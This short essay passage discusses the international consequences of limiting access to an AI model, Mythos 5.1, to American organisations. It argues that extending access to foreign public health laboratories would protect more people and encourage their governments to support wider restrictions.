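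Decisions about who counts as a legitimate scientist affect relations between states as well as medicine. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only American organisations could use it. If such a policy lasted, American laboratories could develop vaccines that foreign ones could not, and a rival might fear that the United States was protecting only itself. Giving foreign public health laboratories access would carry some risk of misuse, but it would protect more people and give those laboratories' governments a reason to support restrictions on everyone else.
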